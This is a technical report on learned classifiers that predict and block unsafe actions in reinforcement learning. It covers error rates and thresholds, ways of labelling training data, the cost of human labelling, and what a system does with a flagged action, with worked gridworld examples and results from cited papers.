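# Learned predictors of unsafe actions in reinforcement learning: error effects and validation thresholds

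## What an unsafe-action predictor does and how it can be wrong

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which action to take in each situation to maximise a numerical reward (Sutton and Barto, 2018). Nobody tells the program which action is correct, so it has to try actions, including ones it has never tried before. In most research this is harmless, because a simulated robot that falls off a cliff can start again immediately, but a real robot can't. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an office-cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but should never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Researchers call the problem of learning without taking such dangerous actions safe exploration.

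An unsafe-action predictor is a classifier (a program that sorts cases into classes) trained on past experience to recognise actions that must not happen. The agent proposes an action, the predictor scores it, and if the score is too high, the system does something else instead. Most of the difficulty comes from the predictor's errors. Because it is trained on limited experience, it will let some unsafe actions through and stop some harmless ones.

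### A grid with one lethal square

A simple example is a four-by-four grid, much like one in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019), with a goal in the bottom right corner and a fire on the second square of the second row. The *agent* is the program that chooses the moves, and it starts in the top left corner. Its *state* is the square it stands on, and its *actions* are up, down, left and right. The *reward* is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else. Entering the fire destroys the agent, so it can't earn any reward after that. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state.

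Nearly every move earns a reward of 0, so reward alone does little to help an agent choose its next move. Agents therefore learn a *value function*, which gives the total reward to expect from a state onwards. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, each extra step of delay before a reward multiplies its value by 0.9. The *Q-value*, written Q(s, a), is the total to expect if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The shortest safe route across the grid takes six moves, so the best first move has a Q-value of 0.9 to the fifth power, about 0.59, while a step into the fire has a Q-value of 0. An agent with correct Q-values could cross safely by choosing the action with the highest Q-value on every square.

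The agent has to learn its Q-values. Q-learning, a common method, starts with arbitrary values and corrects them after every step. Versions that estimate Q-values with a neural network store each step (state, action, reward, next state) in a *replay buffer* and reuse old steps for training. Seurin, Preux and Pietquin (2019), in *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, also recorded whether the system had accepted or rejected each action, and trained a classifier on that record. Predictors are usually trained on stored experience of this kind.

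*Exploration* means choosing an action other than the one that currently looks best, to learn what it does. In ε-greedy, a classic method, the agent picks a random action with a small probability ε and the best-looking action otherwise.

### Why trial and error cannot avoid the first mistake

The agent can act from 14 squares (the goal and the fire end the run), with four actions on each, so there are 56 state-action pairs. Four of them lead into the fire, and the agent cannot tell which four before it has tried any. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) state the general point in *Trial without Error*. Without prior knowledge, a model-free agent, which learns from outcomes and has no model to predict them, avoids a catastrophic action only after trying that action or a similar one. Even after learning the right Q-values, an agent beside the fire with ε at 0.1 still steps into it with probability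 0.1 × ¼, or 2.5%. Across 100 such moments, the chance of at least one fatal step is about 92%.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a collection of small test environments, includes an island where a robot breaks if it enters the water. The robot must stay dry during and after learning, and exploring with random actions cannot guarantee that. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025), which uses the same island, entering the water brings a negative reward and ends the run. This penalty does not solve the problem either, because an agent learns from it only after entering the water.

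A better algorithm cannot solve this problem without a further assumption. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called Heaven or Hell. One of two untried actions leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which. If it tries either action, it risks permanently low reward, but if it tries neither, it may miss the best action available. The paper groups possible solutions by what they assume: that every error is recoverable, that the agent has prior knowledge, or that it can ask for help. Most learning theory assumes that errors are recoverable. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) states that, as a result, trial and error works only where catastrophe is assumed to be impossible.

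The option to do nothing helps only if the agent uses it from the start. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that can either abstain for a guaranteed reward of 0 or act for a reward of at most 1, with no limit on the possible loss. An algorithm that acts on the first round whatever the input has infinite expected regret in the worst case, where regret is the reward lost relative to a reference policy.

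A learned predictor is an unreliable form of prior knowledge. The methods that Plaut and colleagues classify as using prior knowledge give the agent the exact safety constraint or a policy known to be fully safe. A predictor learns from examples, and its examples of unsafe actions must come from a simulator, logs from an earlier system, or a person judging what was about to happen. The first mistake therefore still occurs, or someone foresees it, before the protected agent starts.

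### Where the predictor sits and how to count its errors

At each step, the agent observes the state s and proposes an action a. The predictor takes both and returns a score, say between 0 and 1, for how likely the action is to be unsafe. If the score exceeds the *decision threshold*, the predictor raises a *flag*, and the environment receives a *fallback*, such as a fixed safe action, instead of a. Otherwise, the environment receives a. Saunders and colleagues used this design when they trained a classifier to replace a human who had been blocking catastrophic actions. Other designs use the prediction differently. Intrinsic fear lowers the agent's reward as the predicted danger rises, and action elimination removes actions from the agent's options once confidence that they are invalid is high enough.

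In a grid of 16 squares one could simply write down the four fatal moves. Real tasks have far too many states for that, so the predictor must extrapolate, and somebody must check how well it does so. The check uses *held-out data*, labelled experience that played no part in training. Suppose 1,000 held-out steps from some larger task, 40 of them unsafe, come out like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
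|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe action | 36 | 4 (misses) | 40 |
| Safe action | 54 (false alarms) | 906 | 960 |
| Total | 90 | 910 | 1,000 |

A *miss* is an unsafe action that the predictor fails to flag, and a *false alarm* is a safe action that it flags. *Recall* is the share of unsafe actions that it flags, here 36 out of 40, or 90%, which leaves a miss rate of 10%. The false-alarm rate is 54 out of 960 safe actions, or 5.6%. *Precision* is the share of flags that are correct, here 36 out of 90, or 40%. Precision is low despite the low false-alarm rate because safe actions outnumber unsafe ones by 24 to 1, so flagging even a small fraction of them produces more false alarms than correct flags. Overall accuracy is 94.2%, but a predictor that never flagged anything would score 96%, so accuracy is nearly useless when unsafe actions are rare.

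The word "threshold" has two uses here. The *decision threshold* is the score above which the predictor flags an action as unsafe. If it is set at 0.5, the predictor flags an action that scores 0.62. The *validation threshold* is the performance the predictor must reach on held-out data before anyone uses it. A predictor that falls short is retrained. If the validation threshold is a recall of 95%, the predictor in the table fails, and its flags should not be used yet.

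The decision threshold affects whether a predictor meets the validation threshold. Lowering the decision threshold to 0.2 might let the same predictor catch 39 of the 40 unsafe actions, a recall of 97.5%, and so pass the test, but with perhaps 240 false alarms instead of 54. A validation result therefore holds only for the decision threshold at which it was measured. Saunders and colleagues used both kinds of threshold. They set the classifier's decision threshold to make misses very rare, accepting extra false alarms, and the human stopped supervising once the classifier did well on held-out data.

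### Papers that label the errors the other way round

These errors are usually called "false positives" and "false negatives", but the names are easy to misread in this literature because the "positive" class is whichever one the designers code as 1. If they code unsafe as 1, a miss is a false negative, which is how Saunders and colleagues use the term. The two names swap if the designers code safe as 1.

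Two papers from 2026 do the latter. In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested a learned estimate of future constraint violations on simulated robots. The estimate classed 12.5%, 22.1% and 25.7% of unsafe steps as feasible on the three tasks where violations occurred. They call this miss rate the false-positive rate. Their false-negative rate is the false-alarm rate, which ranged from 9.2% to 32.4% across five tasks. They counted a step as unsafe if any violation followed before the end of the run, so some of these errors come from what the agent did later and not from the estimate.

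Their "precision" is also reversed, and is the share of *unflagged* steps that are safe. In the table above it would be 906 out of 910, or 99.6%, even though most of that predictor's flags are wrong. On the drone task, Keswani and colleagues report 94.4%, but their three published rates for that task imply that about 13% of the steps were unsafe and only about 26% of flags were correct. On the two tasks with no violations, their precision is 100%, as it would be for any predictor.

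Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, trained a predictor of whether a simulated four-legged robot will stay up over the next stretch of time, and compared it with SafeFall, an earlier fall predictor. They too code safe as 1, so their false negatives are false alarms and their false positives are missed falls. On flat ground they report false negatives of 7.4% for their own predictor and 1.6% for SafeFall, and false positives of 8.0% and 16.8%. A reader who took false negatives to mean missed falls, as is usual, would wrongly conclude that SafeFall misses far fewer falls.

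These figures need some caution even after conversion. Under the definitions that Ju and colleagues give, rates of 8.0% and 7.4% imply an accuracy between 92.0% and 92.6%, but they report about 62%, so something in the calculation must differ from its description. They also say in the main text that replaying unsafe examples reduces "false negatives", which makes sense only if the term there means misses, the opposite of its meaning in their appendix.

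The rest of this report uses "miss" and "false alarm" as defined in the table, even where the original paper uses different terms. "Recall" and "precision" always refer to flagging unsafe actions.

### Harmful actions and merely invalid ones

Of the 56 state-action pairs in the small grid, four lead into the fire and 14 push the agent against the outer edge, where it stays put. Bumping into the edge wastes only one step, so its Q-value in the starting corner is 0.9 × 0.59, or about 0.53, not far below the best move's. Actions like this are *invalid*, meaning that they achieve nothing under the rules, whereas unsafe actions have terrible results. Other actions, such as taking the long way round, are just poor choices, and the agent should be free to try them.

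*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) studies invalid actions in a small strategy game. On the largest map, a random choice of which unit to command is valid with probability 0.0034. The standard remedy is masking, which replaces the network's raw scores for invalid actions with a huge negative number so that their probability drops to practically zero. Agents trained with masks averaged a reward of 40 on every map size, while agents penalized for invalid commands averaged 1 or less on all but the smallest map.

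That mask came from the rules of the game. Where there are no written rules, a classifier can supply the mask, and the method is then the same as for unsafe actions. This may be why papers often treat invalid and unsafe actions as one category. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) defines an action as valid only if it is both applicable and safe, so walking into lava and opening a door that isn't there are both invalid. Seurin and colleagues open with examples of overheating motors and damaged equipment, but the forbidden actions in their experiments are movement commands that belong to a different room and text commands such as taking a sword when there is no sword.

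Blocking can also make a harmful action look like an invalid one. If the system rejects a dangerous move and the agent stays where it is with no reward, the agent observes the same outcome as if it had bumped into a wall. Seurin and colleagues work out that Q-learning then values the rejected action at the discount factor times the value of the best action in that state. With a discount factor of 0.99, the dangerous move is valued 1% lower than the best one.

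Predictors of invalid actions and predictors of unsafe actions differ mainly in the harm done when they miss one. A false alarm does much the same damage in both cases, because an agent barred from the only move that leads to the goal can't reach it. But a missed invalid action only wastes a step, while a missed unsafe action may destroy the robot or kill a person. This is a reason to set a high threshold for flagging actions that are merely pointless and a low one for those that are dangerous. It also means that advice about invalid actions does not automatically apply to unsafe ones. Zabounidis and colleagues recommend concentrating accuracy on actions that are rarely valid but essential, such as descending a staircase, because errors on common actions like movement have minimal impact. That seems right for bumps into walls, but it fails for lava, which their own definition includes, because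 stepping into lava is an ordinary movement and missing it once is enough to destroy the agent.

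## Labelling past experience and training the predictor

The agent's replay buffer supplies states and actions for training a predictor, but usually not the labels that mark them as safe or unsafe. A label can come from a person blocking the action, a system rejecting it, or an accident soon afterwards. All of these sources produce some wrong labels, and the predictor learns from those too.

### Labels from a person who blocks actions

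Saunders and colleagues had a person watch an agent play Atari games, and stored every action the agent proposed with a label for whether the person had blocked it. In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation on average. The researchers kept these judgements easy by choosing only catastrophes that a player can avert at the last moment, such as steering the paddle into a forbidden strip at the bottom of the screen. Losing a point in Pong would be much harder to label, because the decisive error often comes hundreds of frames earlier.

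People make labelling mistakes even when the judgement is easy. For the two harder games, Saunders and colleagues reviewed recorded episodes and checked the frames where the classifier disagreed with the human label. In Road Runner, one of these games, correcting labels and retraining made the agent die far less often. But this check catches only occasional slips. If the person always blocks a little too late, the classifier learns to do the same, so there is no disagreement to reveal the error.

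Labels may be late. In *SAFE* (2025), a study of failure detection for robots, annotators watched recordings of failed runs and marked when they would have taken over. That moment is clear when a robot breaks something, but if the robot only got stuck, the annotators placed the mark a few seconds later or after a few failed attempts to grasp the object. They marked nothing in successful runs, although some of those may also have contained early signs of trouble.

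### Labels from a system that rejects actions

The rejections that Seurin and colleagues used as labels were consistent and took no extra work to collect, but the quality of such labels depends on the safeguard that produces them. For example, a temperature limit on a robot's motor rejects commands that would overheat the motor, but it accepts a command that swings the robot's arm into a person, and the record then lists that command as safe. A predictor trained on these labels can help the agent run into the existing safeguard less often, but it can't protect against dangers that the safeguard's designers left out.

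### Labels counted back from a catastrophe

Sometimes the only evidence that earlier steps were dangerous is the accident that followed. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) trained a "fear model" to predict whether a catastrophe is near. After each catastrophe, they labelled the last few states before it dangerous and the earlier states of that episode safe. They call the number of steps labelled dangerous the fear radius. Their model scores states, not state-action pairs, but both kinds of predictor require someone to decide how many steps before the accident to label dangerous.

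Suppose a car crashes on step 100 and needs eight steps to stop, so step 92 is the last one on which braking would prevent the crash. With a window of five steps before the crash, steps 95 to 99 are labelled dangerous, when the crash is already certain, and step 92 is labelled safe. A predictor trained on these labels flags only states in which the crash can no longer be avoided. With a window of 40 steps, steps 60 to 99 are labelled dangerous. The driver still had time to spare on the first 32 of these, so most of the driver's actions there were harmless, and the predictor learns to flag ordinary driving.

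Lipton and colleagues found that a short radius gave inconsistent results in Cart-Pole, a simulated task in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Some agents survived for millions of steps while others kept failing. In the bad runs, the fear model predicted danger on exactly the five moves before a catastrophe, too late to save the pole. In the better runs, it often gave intermediate scores, between 0.1 and 0.5. The researchers widened the radius to 20 steps. In another of their tasks, where a player must not walk off the edge of a hill, five steps were enough because the player can turn back. The right radius depends on how quickly the agent can get out of trouble, which varies between tasks.

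Tao, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation*, call a state "potentially unsafe" if it is safe now but will inevitably lead to an unsafe one. They assume that every such state leads to a violation within some fixed number of steps, whatever the agent does. Labelling with a fixed window requires a similar assumption, because if a violation can be inevitable but further away than the window reaches, the earliest potentially unsafe states are labelled "safe". Tao and colleagues score each action by the largest discounted cost that follows it within the horizon. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a cost of 1, a violation five steps ahead gives a score of 0.59, and one 20 steps ahead gives 0.12. The score falls gradually as the violation gets further away, whereas a fixed window has a sharp cutoff, but a harmless action still gets a high score if the agent makes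 an unsafe mistake soon afterwards.

Another option is to leave out the doubtful steps. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) labels the last K steps before a robot's failure as dangerous and those more than 3K steps before it as safe, and omits the steps in between from training. This helps with uncertain labels near the edge of the window, but not if the recorded time of the failure is wrong. *StepSafe* (2026), on monitoring AI agents, addresses states in which harm can no longer be prevented. It uses a language model to identify, in each unsafe record, the first visible sign of trouble, the boundary at which the agent should stop, and the last action at which someone could still have prevented the harm. A monitor that intervenes after that last action gets no credit for prevention.

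The evidence against long windows is less clear than the evidence against short ones. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) criticises detectors that label every step of a failed run as failure, because this includes normal actions from before anything went wrong. But *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of labelling failed robot runs, and the best one marked all the steps before the failure as dangerous and left out everything after it. On the paper's largest set of tasks, using a fixed window before the failure or including the steps after it made early detection worse.

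This result probably doesn't carry over to a predictor that blocks single actions. Podolinsky and colleagues counted false alarms only on runs that succeeded, so an alarm at the start of a run that later fails doesn't count as false. That makes sense for a monitor that pauses the robot and calls for help, but a predictor that blocks actions would be seriously disruptive if it stopped every harmless early step of the same run.

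### What human labels cost

Human labelling becomes expensive when unsafe actions are rare. Saunders and colleagues start from the obvious: the total time C is the time per label, t, multiplied by the number of observations the person has to label. The predictor needs a certain number of catastrophes among them, N, counting those that the person blocked. To collect these, the person must also watch all the safe observations in between. If there are ρ observations for every catastrophe, the number to label is ρ × N, and so

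C = t × ρ × N.

Here is the formula worked out for the Pong agent that they trained from scratch, and for one that has already learned to avoid the forbidden strip:

| | Fresh agent | Careful agent |
|---|---|---|
| Time per label (t) | 0.8 s | 0.8 s |
| Observations per catastrophe (ρ) | 166 | 100,000 |
| Catastrophes needed (N) | 120 | 120 |
| Observations to label | 19,920 | 12,000,000 |
| Total time (C) | 4.4 hours | 111 days |

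The 111 days, which Saunders and colleagues round to 110, are based on a person working 24 hours a day. At eight hours a day, teaching a classifier a very simple concept would take 333 working days.

Only ρ differs between the two columns. The fresh agent constantly tries to enter the strip at first, but after about 200,000 frames it has learned to avoid it and tries only about once in 100,000 observations. An agent already trained in a similar game might be that careful from the start, and a person would then have to watch 12 million observations to see 120 attempts. So the more careful the agent, the more observations a person must label to train its predictor. Agents that learn faster can make this worse, because they stop supplying examples sooner. Faster labelling doesn't help enough. Saunders and colleagues put the human limit at 0.1 seconds per observation, and even at that speed,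 labelling 12 million observations would take 14 days without a break.

Podolinsky and colleagues also had too few failures to label, though they used no human labellers. Their two robot controllers rarely failed on a standard set of tasks, so the researchers obstructed the camera's view in half of the episodes to produce more failures. Google's Gemini model then labelled the recordings for about one cent per failed episode, so the time per label hardly matters. But these failures had already happened, in simulation or with a robot arm moving objects on a table, and labelling failures afterwards does not help where even one is unacceptable.

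Saunders and colleagues suggest lowering ρ by seeking out catastrophes early on, using an agent that explores aggressively while a person blocks its unsafe actions. They also suggest letting the person rest while the agent is far from danger. This requires an algorithm that calls the person back before any new kind of catastrophe, which is much the same problem as building the predictor.

### One label per step, and few unsafe ones

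Some predictors take a state and output a separate score for every possible action. The agent takes only one action per step, so only one of these scores gets a label. Seurin and colleagues therefore masked the gradient, the correction that training applies to the network, for every action except the one taken. If they had labelled the untried actions as valid, most of those labels would have been wrong, because 12 of the 15 actions in their grid world are forbidden in any one room. The network can still learn about all the actions over time, since the agent tries different ones in similar states.

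Saunders and colleagues avoided the problem by giving the classifier the action as an input, so each example concerns only one action. Neither method produces labels for actions the agent never tries.

The shortage of unsafe examples is a more serious problem. A classifier that always predicts "safe" is nearly always right when unsafe examples are rare, and ordinary training can produce such a classifier. A normal replay buffer worsens the shortage, because it discards old steps to make room for new ones, and a competent agent stops adding dangerous steps. Lipton and colleagues therefore keep dangerous and safe states in separate buffers. They can keep every dangerous state because catastrophes are infrequent, and they draw a fixed share of each training batch (half, in their case) from the danger buffer.

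Weighting or capping examples can also reduce the imbalance between safe and unsafe examples without a second buffer. For their two harder games, Saunders and colleagues reweighted the examples so that the unsafe ones together counted as much as the safe ones. Podolinsky and colleagues weighted their training loss by the ratio of safe to unsafe steps, and *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* caps the number of safe examples per unsafe one.

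All of these methods increase the effect of errors in the unsafe class. With one catastrophe per 166 observations, as for the fresh Pong agent, equal weighting makes each unsafe example count 165 times as much as a safe one. A harmless action that the person blocked by mistake gets the same extra weight, so anyone with limited time to check labels should start with the unsafe ones. Balancing also raises the predictor's scores, which affects where to set the decision threshold.

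Training more often on catastrophic states doesn't seem to replace a predictor. Lipton and colleagues also trained an agent that had no fear model but sampled catastrophic states more often than usual, and it did no better than the standard agent. They suspect that an agent needs to learn about the danger zone around a catastrophe as well as the catastrophe itself.

### When no accident followed

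Another weakness of labelling by counting back from accidents is that it treats every other action as safe. Running a red light is unsafe even when the driver hits nobody, but this method labels it safe because no accident followed.

Zhang and Guo (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, get around this by never labelling anything as safe. They train a classifier F to tell state-action pairs from runs that led to an unsafe state apart from a random sample of *all* pairs, whatever happened next. Write y = 1 for "leads to an unsafe state". The ideal classifier then outputs

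F(s, a) = p(s, a | y = 1) p(y = 1) / [p(s, a | y = 1) p(y = 1) + p(s, a)],

and by Bayes' theorem the risk they want is

p(y = 1 | s, a) = F(s, a) / (1 − F(s, a)).

Suppose one pair occurs 1,000 times in the record, and 200 of those occurrences led to an unsafe state. The pair appears 200 times in the unsafe group and 1,000 times in the general group, so F is 200/1,200, or 1/6. Dividing 1/6 by 5/6 gives 0.2, which is the correct risk. A pair that always leads to an unsafe state appears equally often in both groups, so its F is 0.5 and its risk is 1. This is why Zhang and Guo rescale the classifier's output to lie between 0 and 0.5. The conversion works only if unsafe pairs enter training in their true proportion. Balancing the two groups makes the result too high by a factor of 1/p(y = 1).

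The published algorithm also differs from the formula. It stores only the pair at which the violation happens as unsafe, not the earlier pairs in that run, so the classifier mainly learns to recognise the final step. And it ends the run before adding that pair to the general record, so the general group lacks the pairs it is supposed to share with the unsafe group.

Zhang and Guo tested the method on four simulated robots, with three runs each. It did slightly worse than a leading model-based method on two robots and better on the other two, and it clearly beat two other model-free methods. The experiments don't show how much the contrastive labels contributed, because the full system also stops runs early when the risk is high and subtracts the risk from the reward.

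Their later method handles the missing safe labels differently. Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning*, count a decision as unsafe if a violation follows within a set number of steps, and treat all other decisions as unlabelled. The training loss first treats the unlabelled decisions as safe. It then subtracts an estimate of the error that this causes, based on the known unsafe examples and on λ, the estimated share of all decisions that are unsafe:

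loss = λ L₁(unsafe) + max(−ξ, L₀(unlabelled) − λ L₀(unsafe)).

L₁ is the average loss from labelling a group unsafe, and L₀ is the average loss from labelling it safe. The small constant ξ limits how far below zero the corrected term can go, which reduces overfitting. This correction is sound if the hidden unsafe decisions resemble the known ones. That resemblance is doubtful here, because the known ones all come shortly before a violation and the hidden ones include mistakes made much earlier.

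### Labels for states that nobody has visited

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) describes ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization), which gets its labels from imagined behaviour, whereas the methods above need an unsafe action that somebody took, attempted or blocked. The researchers first train a generative model on recorded experience to learn what states look like and how actions change them. They use it to make up short sequences of behaviour, and a user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. A group of neural networks learns from these labels, and the cycle repeats until the user is satisfied. An agent acts in the real environment only after that, choosing actions by planning with the learned models.

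Each sequence τ is chosen to maximise J(τ) + λ log p(τ), where J measures how useful the sequence's labels would be and p(τ) is its probability under the generative model. Here λ is the weight on realism, not the share of unsafe decisions as above. Reddy and colleagues use four versions of J, which favour behaviour where the networks' predictions differ, behaviour with high predicted reward, behaviour with low predicted reward, and behaviour unlike anything the user has labelled before. Searching for high predicted reward exposes bad behaviour for which the networks' predictions are wrongly high. Searching for low predicted reward finds unsafe states, which also eases the shortage of unsafe examples.

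In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal on a two-dimensional map without entering a trap. It trained in the corner by the goal but started the test in the corner by the trap. ReQueST collected labels without visiting any states, yet it learned to classify every unsafe state correctly, and its agent never entered the trap. Methods that collected labels only on real behaviour never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

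That test favoured ReQueST, though, because the user was a program with access to the true labels and each state was a pair of coordinates, so ReQueST could query any point on the map, including points the agent could not reach. Reddy and colleagues designed the task as a sanity check in which unrealistic queries should work best. In a car-racing game with images, they got the best results by allowing only sequences that were possible under the generative model. In a task like that, the user can label only dangers that the model can depict.

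Reddy and colleagues trained their model on data from random exploration, which may itself enter unsafe states. They argue that this risk is tolerable because many later tasks can reuse the model, and they suggest safe human demonstrations as an alternative.

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, tried that alternative with real people. The agent had to collect apples in a 3D arena without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena to provide data for the model, and labelling the imagined videos took another 10 hours. The labels were hand-drawn curves showing how good or bad each moment was. ReQueST had 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training than a standard agent, which fell more than 900 times even in the best case. Contractors' mistakes caused all of ReQueST's training falls. But its agent collected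 two of the three apples on average, while the standard agent collected all three.

Rahtz and colleagues then removed every recording that contained a fall and repeated the process, and the agent was about as safe as before. This is the best evidence that a model can support useful labels without having seen the accident. It probably worked because the contractors gave negative labels to moments *near* the edge, which safe recordings contain plenty of. Some dangers have no such nearby moments to label. They give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where the change from safe to unsafe is almost instantaneous. For this case, Rahtz and colleagues suggest training the model on plastic cups and hoping that it generalises.

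Imagined sequences also differ from real ones, so a predictor trained only on clean recordings may do badly on a model's blurry forecasts. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) addresses this by training a spill predictor on a generative model's forecasts, which are what the predictor will receive in use. The generative model takes three frames and forecasts the next 13.

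## What happens when the predictor flags an action

When the predictor flags an action, the system can replace it with another, or let it happen and teach the agent to avoid it in future. This choice affects how much damage the predictor's errors do and what the agent learns from them.

### Six responses to a flag

The simplest response is to replace the flagged action. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) describes three substitutes: a random safe action, the output of a fail-safe controller, or the safe action closest to the proposal, called projection. The system can also resample from the agent's policy until an action passes, as conservative safety critics do. Masking removes all flagged actions before the agent chooses and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. Alternatively, a safe policy can take over, often for several steps, as in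 some grid-world experiments.

The other two responses change what the agent learns but don't by themselves stop the flagged action. One subtracts a penalty from the reward, as in intrinsic fear, and the other lowers the action's Q-value below those of valid actions.

| Response | Cost of one miss | Cost of one false alarm | Recovery from the false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace | The unsafe action happens | One step goes to the substitute | Only after someone corrects the predictor |
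| Resample | The unsafe action happens | The agent's next choice happens instead | Only after someone corrects the predictor |
| Mask | The unsafe action happens | The action is unavailable on that visit | After correction, starting from the action's old score |
| Hand over | The unsafe action happens | Several steps go to the safe policy | After the handover ends, but the same state can trigger it again |
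| Penalise | The unsafe action happens and brings no penalty | A good action looks worse | Possible through further tries, once the penalties stop |
| Lower the Q-value | The action's value stays too high | A good action's value drops | Possible if the agent still explores the action |

If the predictor misses an unsafe action, the agent's ability to recover depends on how severe the accident is, not on how the system responds to flags. A robot that bumps into a wall can learn from the collision unless it breaks. Penalizing a flagged action doesn't prevent the accident, even when the flag is correct, so penalties suit tasks where some accidents are acceptable during learning.

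Resampling and masking are riskier than a safe fallback when most of the policy's proposals are unsafe. Suppose 90% of a robot's proposals in a given state are unsafe, and the predictor has the error rates from the earlier table, missing 10% of unsafe actions and flagging 5.6% of safe ones. With a safe fallback, the robot executes an unsafe action 9% of the time. With resampling, 9% of draws are unsafe and pass, while 9.4% are safe and pass, so the robot executes an unsafe action 49% of the time. Masking gives the same result. The fallback has this advantage only if it is safe in that state. Braking on a busy road, for example, is not always safe.

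Krasowski and colleagues compared replacement, projection and masking on a simulated pendulum and a simulated quadrotor. All three methods kept the agent safe, and replacement performed best on average across five learning algorithms. Their safety check was calculated from a model of the system and could raise false alarms but never miss an unsafe action. A learned predictor may miss some. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports tests of both kinds of check on two simulated robot tasks. With a valid filter, there were no violations, and the agent earned at least as much reward as the unprotected baseline. An approximate learned filter reduced violations but did not eliminate them.

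### Recording the proposed action or the executed one

When the system replaces a flagged action, the environment responds to the replacement, not to the action the agent proposed. Suppose that in the four-by-four grid the agent stands directly above the fire and proposes to move down. The predictor flags the move, and the system moves the agent right instead. Moving right is the best option there, with a Q-value of 0.9 to the fourth power, about 0.66. If the replay buffer pairs this outcome with the proposed move down, the agent learns a Q-value of 0.66 for stepping into the fire, the same as for moving right. It will then keep proposing to move into the fire, and the predictor could miss it each time.

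If the buffer holds the *executed* action, the agent learns the correct value of moving right but nothing about moving down. Krasowski and colleagues list two further options. The first stores the proposed action but subtracts a penalty from the reward. A penalty of 0.1 would lower the learned value of the fatal move to 0.56, which is low enough to make the agent prefer moving right. The second trains the agent on both the penalised proposal and the executed action. In their experiments, adding a penalty improved training.

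Which action to record also depends on the learning algorithm. On-policy algorithms learn from actions the current policy chose, so an action the safeguard chose doesn't fit. Off-policy algorithms, such as Q-learning, can also learn from actions the current policy didn't choose. Krasowski and colleagues therefore expect the proposed action to suit on-policy learning and the executed one to suit off-policy learning. *FAITH* (2026) follows this pattern with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common on-policy algorithm. Its updates use the probability of the proposed action and the rewards that followed the executed one.

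*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends training the critic, the network that estimates values, on the executed action. Otherwise the critic attributes outcomes to actions the agent never took. This doesn't really conflict with the advice for on-policy learning, because the critic in PPO normally estimates the value of a state and doesn't take an action as input.

Ju and colleagues store both actions, which seems the best default. The predictor's training data needs the same care. If the record pairs the blocked move into the fire with the outcome of the safe step that replaced it, the next version of the predictor will learn that moving into the fire is safe. If the record contains only the safe substitutes, the predictor will have few examples of the actions it must judge. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes this problem for a safety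 critic that learns from a cautious policy's actions. In one of its examples, that policy might never grasp a bag, so the critic's training data rarely includes what happens when a robot drags the bag along a table.

### Many proposals, one executed action

Suppose a robot can choose any speed from 0 to 10, speeds above 4 are unsafe, and the safeguard replaces an unsafe speed with the nearest safe one. Proposals of 5, 7 and 10 all become 4, so they all lead to the same next state and reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this *action aliasing*. If the best speed is 3 and the agent currently proposes 7, nothing in its experience shows that 6 is closer to the best speed.

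How this affects learning depends on where the designers put the safeguard. If they treat it as part of the environment, the critic learns values for proposals. A perfect critic would give every proposed speed from 4 to 10 the same value, so the policy, which improves by moving towards higher values, would have no slope to follow. If the safeguard is part of the policy, the critic learns values only for executed speeds, and training works backwards through the projection to adjust the proposal. But changing the proposal from 7 to 6.9 still gives an executed speed of 4, so the correction is zero however accurate the critic is. When the safeguard is part of the environment, errors in a learned critic can leave some slope.

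Markgraf and colleagues prove that both designs have the same optimal value function. They also prove that the designs make identical updates when the policy is random and the critic scores only states, as in the algorithm A2C. The designs can differ for algorithms with deterministic policies, which always propose the same action in a given state. They tested one such algorithm, TD3, on four simulated tasks with seven training runs each.

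They also tried remedies. For a safeguarded environment, they subtracted a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions. For a safeguarded policy, they either added that distance to the policy's training loss or trained a second critic to predict future penalties. The table gives average returns (total rewards, so closer to zero is better), with the best result for each remedy column:

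| Task | Environment, no remedy | Policy, no remedy | Environment, best penalty | Policy, best remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −10.5 | −13.2 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −66.3 | −42.8 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −51.3 | −32.7 | −26.1 |
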